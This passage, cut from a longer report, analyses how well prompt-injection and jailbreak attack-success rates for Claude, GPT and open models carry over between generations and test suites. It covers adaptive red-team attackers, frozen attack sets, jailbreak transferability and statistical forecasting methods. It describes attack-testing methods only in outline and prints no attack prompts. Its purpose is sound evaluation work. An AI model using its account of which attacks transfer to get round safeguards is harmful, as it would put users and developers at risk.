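| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 2.0% | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |

In 2025, Anthropic published rates for an earlier browser test, in which an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts per environment.

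| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red and reports direct and indirect injections separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that failed against Astra, so Astra's attack-success rates below are 100% minus that share. The GPT-5.6 rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol is the flagship GPT-5.6 model, Terra is cheaper and Luna is the fastest.

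| Model | GPT-Red, direct | GPT-Red, indirect | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | | | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 0.05% | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) | | 3.32% | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | | 2.94% | 43.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0.01% | 0.21% | | 8.5% |

Both Gray Swan columns allow 15 attempts. Anthropic ran the smaller set through OpenAI's public service, which may include safeguards. Astra's 8.5% is for a version with safeguards enabled. That figure and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different sets of attacks, so their ratio doesn't show how much safer Opus 5 is.

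### Reversals within one generation

Opus 5 has a lower attack-success rate than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's suite (2.0% against 5.9%) but a higher one in the browser test without safeguards (3.70% against 0.93%). A buyer looking for the lower rate would choose a different model depending on which of the two results they saw.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different sample of scenarios could change either comparison. Red-teamers succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in nine, so the fourfold difference comes mostly from how often repeated attempts worked. Gray Swan's suite has only 28 scenarios, so rates of 2.0% and 5.9% are equivalent to about 0.6 and 1.7 scenarios.

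Mythos 5 is a clearer case. It also had a lower attack-success rate than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's suite, but red-teamers succeeded against it in 71 browser scenarios, compared with nine for Sonnet 5, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. With the strongest safeguards on, all three models had an attack-success rate of zero in the browser test.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on GPT-Red's indirect attacks and Gray Swan's suite. Luna has the lowest attack-success rate of the three on the first and the highest on the second, and Sol the reverse. Three models would reverse by chance one time in six, and their GPT-Red rates are close enough that the order may be noise. Even so, someone who had only the GPT-Red rates would have had no reason to expect Luna's Gray Swan rate to be more than twice Sol's.

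### From one generation to the next

Let $y_{m,s}$ be the logit of model $m$'s attack-success rate on suite $s$. One base rate is the change on a single suite when a new model replaces an old one:

$$\Delta_s = y_{\text{new},s} - y_{\text{old},s}$$

Here are the changes for the five successions in the tables, without added safeguards for Claude models.

| Succession | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | browser (2025 test) 0.0 |
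| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | coding −3.8, computer use −1.8, browser −4.7 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Gray Swan −1.0, coding −2.6, computer use −2.7, browser −2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan −1.4, GPT-Red direct −1.6, GPT-Red indirect −2.9 |

No rate rose noticeably. The median of the five successions' average changes was a fall of 2.0, which would turn a rate of 10% into about 1.5%. But two successions brought almost no change, and Sonnet 5's fall of 4.7 in the browser test took the rate from half of all attempts to under 1%.

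The change also depends on the model's settings. With thinking off, the fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was 3.9 on coding and only 1.6 in the browser. Without thinking, Opus 4.8 was easier to attack on coding tasks (17.44%, against 7.03% with thinking) but harder to attack in the browser (17.8%, against 31.5% with thinking). Forecasters should apply a base rate from runs with thinking on only to other runs with thinking on.

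The choice of predecessor matters even more. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 less than four weeks before Opus 5. The logit of Opus 5's attack-success rate was 1.1 lower than Sonnet 5's on Gray Swan's suite and 1.4 lower on computer use, but 0.6 higher on coding and 1.4 higher in the browser. Rates fell or held steady within each line of models, but a company's newest model was not always its most resistant.

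A new model can improve greatly against its developer's own attacker but hardly at all on an outside suite. OpenAI used its attacker, GPT-Red, in training GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. According to The Hacker News (2026), one class of direct attacks discovered by GPT-Red succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and under 10% on Sol, a drop of more than 5.1 logits. Yet Sol's rate on Gray Swan's indirect attacks was almost the same as GPT-5.5's. These comparisons involve different older models and different kinds of attack, but a forecaster who had applied the improvement on direct attacks to Gray Swan's suite would have been far too optimistic.

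### From one suite to another

The other base rate is the gap between two suites for a single model:

$$G_m = y_{m,\text{target}} - y_{m,\text{source}}$$

If this gap were the same for every model, a forecaster could measure it on an old model and add it to a new model's score on the source suite. Here are the gaps for Claude models without safeguards, with Gray Swan's suite as the source.

| Target | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
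|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +0.3 | −1.8 | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Computer use | +0.3 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Browser | +2.1 | +2.8 | −1.9 | +0.6 |

The browser gap is too unstable to carry forward to later models. It varies by 4.7 in log-odds, about a hundredfold difference in odds. Adding the gap from Opus 4.8 to the later models' Gray Swan scores gives browser forecasts of 14% for Opus 5, 33% for Sonnet 5 and 17% for Mythos 5. The measured rates were 3.70%, 0.93% and 29.7%, so the forecasts were much too high for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and much too low for Mythos 5.

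The computer-use gap looks steadier, ranging from −1.0 to −1.3 for the three models released in June and July. But that test has only 14 scenarios, and all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of them. Applying Opus 4.8's gap to Opus 5 would have given a forecast of 2.6%, almost five times the measured 0.54%.

The tests also count successes differently, which affects the size of each gap. But from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Gray Swan's rate fell by about 0.9 at a single attempt and 1.0 at 15 attempts, so the counting rule probably isn't why the gaps changed.

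The two base rates are linked by a simple identity:

$$G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{old}} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{source}}$$

The gap therefore stays constant only if both suites improve by the same amount. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the coding, computer-use and browser tests each improved by 1.4 to 1.6 more than Gray Swan's suite did. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, OpenAI's indirect test improved by 1.5 more than Gray Swan's larger set, but its direct test improved by only 0.2 more. Both developers thus made more progress on their own tests than on the shared suite. One possible reason is that developers look for weaknesses with their own tests and fix them, although Anthropic doesn't train its models on the browser environments. The similarity between Anthropic's results and OpenAI's indirect result could also be a coincidence, since the data cover only two successions.

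The gap between direct and indirect injection also differed between Sol and Astra. On GPT-Red's attacks, the indirect rate was 4.4 above the direct rate for Sol and 3.0 above it for Astra. Rounding could account for part of this difference because the direct rates are so close to zero.

A model can look much safer inside a particular product than on a general suite. OpenAI tested *dots*, an always-on agent powered by Astra, by having GPT-Red revise malicious emails in response to the agent's behaviour. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. Because they came from 100 chains of related attempts, the upper bound on the success rate for a new chain is about 3%. Astra's rate on Gray Swan's suite was 8.5% within 15 attempts. This gap includes the effect of the product's own rules, since the agent had instructions on when to ask the user for approval.

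#### The effect of a safeguard

Adding safeguards within one suite had a more consistent effect across models than switching suites did. In the 2025 browser test, Anthropic's improved safeguards lowered the logit of the attack-success rate by 1.7 to 2.1 for all four models. In the 2026 computer-use test, safeguards lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8 for all five models. In the coding test, they lowered it by 1.1 to 1.6 for four models, but by only 0.1 for Mythos 5.

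A forecaster can therefore make a reasonable estimate of a new Claude model's protected rate on one of these tests from its unprotected rate, if the safeguard and the attacker stay the same. The estimate doesn't carry over to another suite, because Anthropic's safeguards had about twice as much effect on coding as on computer use.

### Attacks collected on older models

A falling attack-success rate on a fixed set of attacks can exaggerate progress, because the attacks were chosen for having worked on older models. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible attacks, 50 work on an old model and 50 work on a new one, with 10 working on both. The models are equally robust, but a tester who keeps only the 50 attacks that worked on the old model will measure a success rate of 100% for the old model and 20% for the new one.

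The new model's 20% attack-success rate is higher than its 5% rate on the whole pool, because attacks that beat one model are more likely than average to beat another. But an attacker who searched the same pool for attacks on the new model could find 50 that work every time. A frozen suite can therefore be harder than random attacks and still understate how often new attacks would succeed.

Gray Swan's newer suite reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Its attacks come from an extension of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Anthropic kept the attacks that transferred well between models, so the suite tests a new model for weaknesses that several models shared. It cannot include attacks on weaknesses unique to the new model. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were targets in the competition, and Anthropic warns that their scores aren't comparable with those of models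 that weren't.

Adding newer attacks to the suite coincided with a higher attack-success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on the original 1,130 attacks and 27.0% on the set of 1,810, which includes attacks from an April round, a rise of 0.4 on the logit scale. New scenarios or different test settings could also have contributed. The April attacks came out before Sol did, so even the larger set doesn't include attacks that people developed against Sol.

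Anthropic's coding test has a similar bias. Shade trains on the test scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then runs the resulting attacks on the latest ones. Sonnet 4.6 was among the models Shade trained against, which should exaggerate the drop of 3.8 from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

Experts in Anthropic's prize contest with Gray Swan used fresh attacks and didn't know which model was which, so the results help check those from the frozen test. On coding tasks, the attack-success rate fell from 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.1% for Sonnet 5, or by about 3.5 in logit. (The 0.1% is rounded, so the true fall could be 3.1 to 4.2.) The contest used different scenarios, but its result suggests most of the improvement in the frozen test was real. The fall in logit was 2.0 across all tasks and only 0.9 on tool use.

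OpenAI's card for Astra includes a set of static jailbreaks that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This helps show whether Astra had only learned one attacker's style, but it doesn't correct for selection bias, since both halves targeted older models. OpenAI also tested Astra with adaptive attackers over several turns, which is better evidence because those attackers could respond to Astra's own weaknesses.

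#### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how selection enters a benchmark at three stages. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Maple and colleagues took all the jailbreaks from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. For each one, they tried several configurations on about 15 separate requests and three existing models, and kept the configurations that succeeded most often. The suite therefore favours techniques that were already known and configurations that worked on those three models. They couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, partly because newer models may resist older attacks and partly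 because the papers define success differently.

The team screened about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two models (16.7%) answered unsafely. It then favoured requests that most of the models had answered safely. The eight tested models gave unsafe answers only 11.08% of the time on average. Some requests probably passed the cutoff by luck, which could explain some of the drop. The eight tested models may also have been safer than the screening models.

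To keep the comparison fair, MLCommons excludes models that helped to create the attacks from the models it tests. One slipped through. A version of Qwen2.5-7B had generated prompts for one of the 11 attacks and was also among the three models used to choose configurations. If $R$ is its unsafe rate over all 11 attacks, removing the affected attack could lower the rate to no less than

$$\frac{11R - 1}{10} = R - \frac{1-R}{10}$$

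which is the case where that attack always worked. For a rate of 40%, the largest possible correction is six percentage points. This bound covers only the attack that Qwen helped to write. It doesn't cover the advantage that the other ten attacks gained because the team had chosen their settings partly for success against Qwen.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have refused because they recognised the jailbreak's form, although errors by the judge or a failure to understand the altered request could have had the same effect.

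### The same family or every developer?

A forecaster has to decide whether to compare a new Claude model only with earlier Claude models or also with other companies' models. The choice depends partly on how often attacks that work on one model also work on another.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts and graded the responses with StrongREJECT's judge. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average grade, and counted the jailbreak as a success on the target model if its best grade there was at least 0.5.

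The similarity of two models was measured on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model had a list of the 100 others it represented most similarly inside its network, and the measure was how much the two models' lists overlapped. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure didn't depend on which requests the models refused.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its strength on the other. None of the very similar pairs had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When Angell and colleagues trained models to become more similar, jailbreaks transferred better between them, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer and not just a sign of shared ancestry.

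The study's 380 pairs all come from the same 20 models, and they give only 190 distinct values because its measure of transfer averages both directions. The study covers jailbreaks on open models, while the system cards cover mostly prompt injection on commercial ones.

If the result holds for those models too, many of the old attacks should still work on a small update to an existing model, and the frozen suite should still be informative about it. A model with a new design or a very different training process would share fewer weaknesses with its predecessors, so its attack-success rate could drop sharply on the old attacks without dropping as much on new ones.

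The Gray Swan results support using earlier models in the same family to forecast a new model's attack-success rate. Apart from Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were targets in the competition, the Claude models in the table range from 2.0% to 5.9%, while the other companies' models with published figures range from 16.5% to 43.9%. The family is less useful for forecasting the size of the next change. The falls between successive OpenAI models on Gray Swan's suites were almost zero and 1.4, and Opus's fall of 1.0 lies between them. With so few examples, using every developer's changes gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. In the browser test, even models from the same family ranged from 0.93% to 31.5% within about two months.

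### How few pairs can be compared

To measure whether the gap between two suites carries forward, a forecaster needs an old and a new model tested on both suites with the same attacks, attempt budgets and safeguards. The published figures in these tables include only three such pairs: Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Shade's training compromises Sonnet 4.6's coding result, and only the Opus and GPT pairs include a Gray Swan suite.

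Developers keep replacing the benchmark suites. Anthropic has retired the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.000 on OpenAI's test for connected apps and 0.910 on its test for function calls.

A test can also change while keeping a similar name. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in Anthropic's coding test, yet attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in the later coding test. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 in that later test was 12.71%, so the test had probably become harder. Anyone who compared the two Opus results directly would mistake a change of attacker for a decline in safety.

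Other developers add few pairs because they publish less. VentureBeat found no attack-success rates by task type or number of attempts in GPT-5.2's card, and no absolute rates in Gemini 3's.

Three successions can't support a narrow forecast. If past and future changes came from the same distribution, the next one would fall within the range of $n$ earlier ones with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 50% for three and 90% for 19. These three come from two companies in a single summer, so they are less varied than independent draws, and the true chance for three is probably below 50%.

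## Which statistical models predict the score on a suite not yet run?

Three successions give only a weak base rate, but dozens of older models may have results on the relevant suites, and a statistical model can use all those results at once. Researchers have tried four main kinds of statistical model, mostly on image classifiers or capability tests. The kinds differ mainly in what a forecaster must already know about the target suite.

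### A line between two suites

The simplest approach fits a straight line through models that have results on both suites:

$$y_{m,\text{target}} = a + b\,y_{m,\text{source}} + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $y_{m,s}$ is again the logit of model $m$'s attack-success rate on suite $s$, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the residual from the line. The forecaster estimates $a$ and $b$ from older models, then puts in the new model's source rate. Carrying an old model's gap forward is the special case in which $b = 1$ and $a$ comes from a single model.

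The reason to expect a line at all comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and a line described the drop. On CIFAR-10 it was

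$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%$$

For a network that scored 93.5% on the old photographs, the line gives 85.3%, and the network actually scored 85.2%. (That network helped to determine the line, so the match is not a true forecast.)

A line in raw percentages can't hold everywhere. This one predicts a negative accuracy on the new test when accuracy on the old test is below 43%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) rescaled both axes with the probit, a function similar to the logit, and tested the pattern on more than 3,000 models. R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line explains, was 0.991 between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same labels but photographs from another source. It was 0.984 between older and newer satellite images.

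Some shifts broke the pattern. On images of tumour tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that models that do better on the source do worse on the target. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger.

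Another exception involves a test set built much as testers build attack suites. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) included ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these photographs, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. If testers keep attacks because they worked on particular models, the suite's results could bend in a similar way, and a line fitted to models on one side of the bend would predict poorly for models on the other.

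Taori and colleagues also measured how far each model sits from the line, which they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the original and shifted test sets, and $\beta$ is the line's prediction. They fitted $\beta$ only to models without special training for robustness, and these followed the line most closely. That is a problem for forecasts of attack-success rates, because developers of commercial language models nearly always add safety training, and each does it differently.

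#### Lines under attack

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. It measured accuracy under attack, which is closer to an attack-success rate.

R² was above 0.9 for most of the 23 shifts in which the photographs changed and the attack stayed the same. When the attack changed, R² depended on how different the new attack was. It stayed above 0.7 if the attacker could make larger changes to the pixels or faced a different limit on their total size. For two attacks of another kind, R² was close to zero in one of the main CIFAR-10 experiments, so robustness to the familiar attack did not help predict robustness to those two. One model ranked 70th on the original test and third when the unfamiliar photographs and attacks were included.

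Language models showed a similar contrast on AgentDojo. Their rankings mostly stayed the same when the office tasks changed, but not when the attacker's text moved to a different channel.

Li, Wang and colleagues removed the weaker models and found that the line fitted even worse on the changes in photographs where it already fitted poorly. The models that did not fit the line were mostly the best ones, which is a further problem for anyone interested in the safest models.

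None of these studies fits a line between language models' attack-success rates on two suites. Anthropic's figures allow a very small attempt, with Gray Swan's suite as the source and the coding test without safeguards as the target. Fitted to Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the line is

$$y_{\text{coding}} = 5.05 + 2.73\,y_{\text{Gray Swan}}$$

with an R² of 0.90. For Sonnet 5, which had a Gray Swan rate of 5.9%, the line gives a coding rate of 7.5%. Anthropic measured 0.31%. The high R² meant little, because three unrelated points would fit a line that well about one time in five. Miller and colleagues had hundreds of models for most of their lines.

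*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for correct answers by replacing accuracy with the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. This share can follow a line similar to the one for accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues found that this also worked for attacked images, with an R² of 0.99 on one shift and 0.95 on another. An equivalent for language models might not need a judge, but it would still require running the new model on the target suite.

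### One trait or several

A line requires older models that have run both suites. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can link suites even if most models have run only some of the items. It assumes that an unobserved quantity, a latent trait, drives a model's results on all of them. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, the probability that an attack succeeds against model $m$ on item $i$ is

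$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_m-d_i)}}$$

where $v_m$ is the model's vulnerability and $d_i$ is the item's difficulty for the attacker. The logit of $P_{mi}$ is therefore just $v_m - d_i$.

Suppose testers have attacked two invented models many times, Rowan on three items and Hazel on only the first two so far.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 27% | 4.7% | not run |
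| Rowan | 73% | 27% | 4.7% |

In logits, Hazel's rates are −1 and −3, and Rowan's are 1, −1 and −3. Only the differences between $v$ and $d$ matter, so the forecaster can set the difficulty of item 1 to zero. Hazel's vulnerability is then −1 and Rowan's is 1, and item 2 has a difficulty of 2 whichever model one uses to work it out. Rowan's result on item 3 gives that item a difficulty of 4. The forecast for Hazel is −1 − 4 = −5, or 0.7%. (With real data the numbers never match this neatly, and software searches for the values that best fit all the successes and failures.)

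Hazel is two logits below Rowan on every item, so under this model no suite could ever reverse their order. But real models do change places. Gemini-3-Flash was far more resistant than GPT-4.1 to text in a tool's output and far less resistant to the same text in a tool's description. Representing that takes at least two traits:

$$\text{logit}(P_{mi}) = \sum_k a_{ik}v_{mk} - d_i$$

where $a_{ik}$ measures how strongly item $i$ depends on trait $k$. Factor models apply the same idea to whole benchmark scores. Every extra trait adds unknowns that the forecaster has to estimate for the target suite before making a forecast.

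Desai and colleagues tested how much worse predictions are when a model uses one trait for two benchmarks instead of a separate trait for each. For pairs of benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, they hid 20% of the scores and predicted them with both models. They compared the two sets of predictions by AUC, the probability that a score of 1 gets a higher prediction than a score of 0.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
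|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains look small partly because both versions also estimate each item's difficulty, which accounts for some of the AUC regardless of the traits. The largest gain may arise partly because refusal and over-refusal scores are negatively correlated, and a single trait in a one-parameter model can't raise one while lowering the other. A model that allowed a negative $a_{ik}$ could use that correlation.

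A single trait fits capability scores better than attack-success rates because a model with more knowledge and better reasoning tends to do better on most capability tests. An attack-success rate depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it detects an attack, and safety training can change one without the other. It also depends on whether the model can complete the attacker's task, so a more capable model may have a worse score.

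#### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a few shared traits to forecast results on harder tasks. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and reduced them to a short list of numbers per model, $S_m$, the weighted totals that capture most of the differences between models. They then related the target score to those numbers:

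$$\text{logit}(\text{score}_{m,\text{target}}) \approx \alpha + \beta \cdot S_m$$

Within a family $f$ of models, $S_m$ rises roughly in a line with the logarithm of the computing power $C_m$ that went into training:

$$S_m \approx \nu_f + \theta_f \log C_m$$

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, but the first equation is the same for all of them. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and report that it accurately predicted the performance of stronger ones, including GPT-4's performance as an agent based on its scores on simpler tests.

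A forecaster could put an attack-success rate on the left of the first equation, but the scores behind $S_m$ would then have to include safety tests, since two equally capable models may have had very different safety training. The second equation would be of little use, because computing power doesn't determine how a developer trains a model to refuse.

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, used a related regression to predict people's judgements from benchmark scores. They scored four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 160 benchmarks and had people compare the models' answers with GPT-3.5's. They then fitted the regression to three of the models and predicted the human scores of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the four models differ mainly in size, and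 a regression on size alone might have been as accurate.

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues also found that three dimensions accounted for all the correlations between benchmarks and human scores, but four models could not have produced more than three, however many abilities lay behind the scores. Most relevant to attacks, human scores for safety and for two adversarial categories were negatively correlated with most benchmarks. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

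### Rating what a task demands

Lines and latent traits need somebody's results on the target suite. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by describing the tasks. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much a question demands of something such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model applies the rubrics to every question. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a predictor

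$$P_{mi} = f_m(x_{i1}, \ldots, x_{i18})$$

where $x_{i1}$ to $x_{i18}$ are the ratings of question $i$ and $f_m$ is learned from model $m$'s successes and failures on other questions. To forecast a new benchmark, one needs only the text of its questions.

The tests covered 63 tasks and included the hard cases, in which the predictor had seen no question from the same task or even from the same benchmark. The predictor did better than those that worked directly from the question text, and its advantage was largest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. But the tasks measured knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model resists an attack, and none of the 18 rubrics measures how harmful a request is or how well an attacker has disguised it.

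A safety version would need scales of its own. Suppose a forecaster rates each attacked scenario from 0 to 5 on how well the attacker has disguised the aim ($x_1$) and on how much the user has left for the agent to decide ($x_2$), and finds that for an invented model

$$\text{logit}(P) = -5 + x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

Attacks would succeed 1.1% of the time on a source suite with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The forecast success rate for a target suite not yet run, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, would be 27%.

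The coefficients are hard to learn. If every attack in the source suite is blunt, $x_1$ is always zero and its effect can't be estimated. If a model fails only twice in 1,000 attempts, the forecaster also learns very little about which features caused the failures. So the forecaster needs varied suites, including some on which attacks succeed fairly often. Adaptive attacks are a separate problem because their final text doesn't exist until the attacker has tried the model. A rater couldn't describe such an attack in advance, but could describe the attacker's goal, access and budget.

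### Cheap tests in place of expensive ones

A forecaster can also choose a source test because it is quick to run. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) examined how well quick tests predict the results of a long automated attack. They simulated a strong attacker by combining six published methods, which together made 727 attempts on each of 300 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. In total, they ran more than seven million attempts across 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

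They compared this rate with three others that take little compute to measure. The one that takes the least is the share of plain requests, with no attack, that the model answered harmfully. The other two came from quick attacks that need more access to the model than an ordinary user has. A plain request took about a second on one processor, compared with 1,731 seconds for the full set of attacks.

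Across model families, the ranking of models by their harmful responses to plain requests best matched their ranking under the full attack, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Kendall's tau was 0.83, so about 91% of pairs of models kept their order. But models generally answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests harmfully unless the full attack succeeded on them almost every time, so a straight line fitted these results badly. The best linear correlation, 0.87, came from a different low-compute test and corresponds to an R² of 0.76, well below that of the best linear fits for image classifiers. These figures measure how well the tests agree on models already evaluated with both. Beyer and colleagues did not fit a formula on some models and use it to predict results for the rest.

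In Golchin and Wetter's study, attack-success rates on original and rewritten requests from the same source, AdvBench, had a rank correlation of only about 0.2. This study and the Fast Proxies study differ in both their attacks and the models they tested. The small open models in the Fast Proxies study ranged from very weak to fairly robust, while Golchin and Wetter tested leading commercial models, which nearly always refused the original requests.

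Floor effects also limit proxies. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests gave the best ranking only when there were at least 50 of them, and they expect this threshold to rise as models become more robust.

Their source and target also used the same requests and the same pair of judges. The high correlations are therefore evidence about predicting scores from a weak attack to a stronger one on the same requests, not about predicting scores on new tasks.

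### Models that behave alike

The newest of these methods treats a new model as similar to the older models whose answers resemble its own. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected answers from 82 models by 24 developers and used 79 of the models for prediction. They attacked the models with 2,622 single messages, each the last message of a multi-turn attack from the MultiBreak benchmark.

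To compare models, they send each one the same small set of $m$ messages, called probes. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $\mu_i$ is the table of these numbers for model $i$, the distance between two models is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$$

where the double bars take the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They then place the models on a map with eight dimensions that preserves these distances as well as it can. In one of their tests, the forecast for a new model was simply the average attack-success rate of its five nearest neighbours:

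$$\hat{r}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in N_5} r_j$$

The main experiment drew 50 models at random, used them to predict the other 29, and repeated this 200 times. Each prediction combined the map with the new model's own success rate on the probes, using weights chosen by testing on the 50 known models. The model's own success rate got 17% of the weight with one probe and 84% with 50 probes.

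The main result is a score of 0.94 for identifying the most vulnerable quarter of the models. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged models that are vulnerable) against recall (the share of vulnerable models that are flagged). Random guessing would score about 0.25. The map alone scored 0.87 with 50 probes and a keyword judge.

But with 50 probes, combining the map with the new model's own success rate lowered the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with using that success rate alone. The probes were a random sample of the target suite, so most of the 0.94 comes from running a small part of the suite that the method is supposed to predict.

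With five probes, the map was more useful. It scored 0.67 on its own, compared with 0.59 for the success rate on the probes. A Rasch model fitted to the same data also did well, and beat the map alone with ten or more probes. Combining all three worked best. With five probes, the combination had an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model. With an error of that size, a forecaster can still spot very vulnerable models but can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%.

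Helm and colleagues also ran a test closer to forecasting scores on a new suite. They built the map from probes in one category of harm and used it to predict success rates in each of the others. The predictions were always more accurate than the average of all models, and for most categories they were also more accurate than the average of models from the same developer. Harmless probes worked about as well as probes from a typical harmful category. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on harmless prompts predicted how well jailbreaks transferred between models. A forecaster may therefore learn something about a model's attack-success rate without attacking the model.

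All the categories, however, came from one benchmark with one format. MultiBreak covers nearly all of HarmBench's harmful goals, but HarmBench uses different attacks for them. Helm and colleagues leave other suites to future work.

The same method worked on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different sets of instructions. The attack-success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% depending on the instructions alone. With 50 probes, the score for finding the most vulnerable quarter was 0.86. A forecaster can therefore use the method for versions of a product as well as for different models.

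### What each method needs, and what its tests left out

The table lists the two versions of the fourth approach separately. "Left out" means data that the researchers excluded from fitting and then predicted.

| Method | Needed from the target suite | Needed from the new model | Left out in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line between suites | Older models' rates | Its rate on the source suite | Nothing: most studies report fit |
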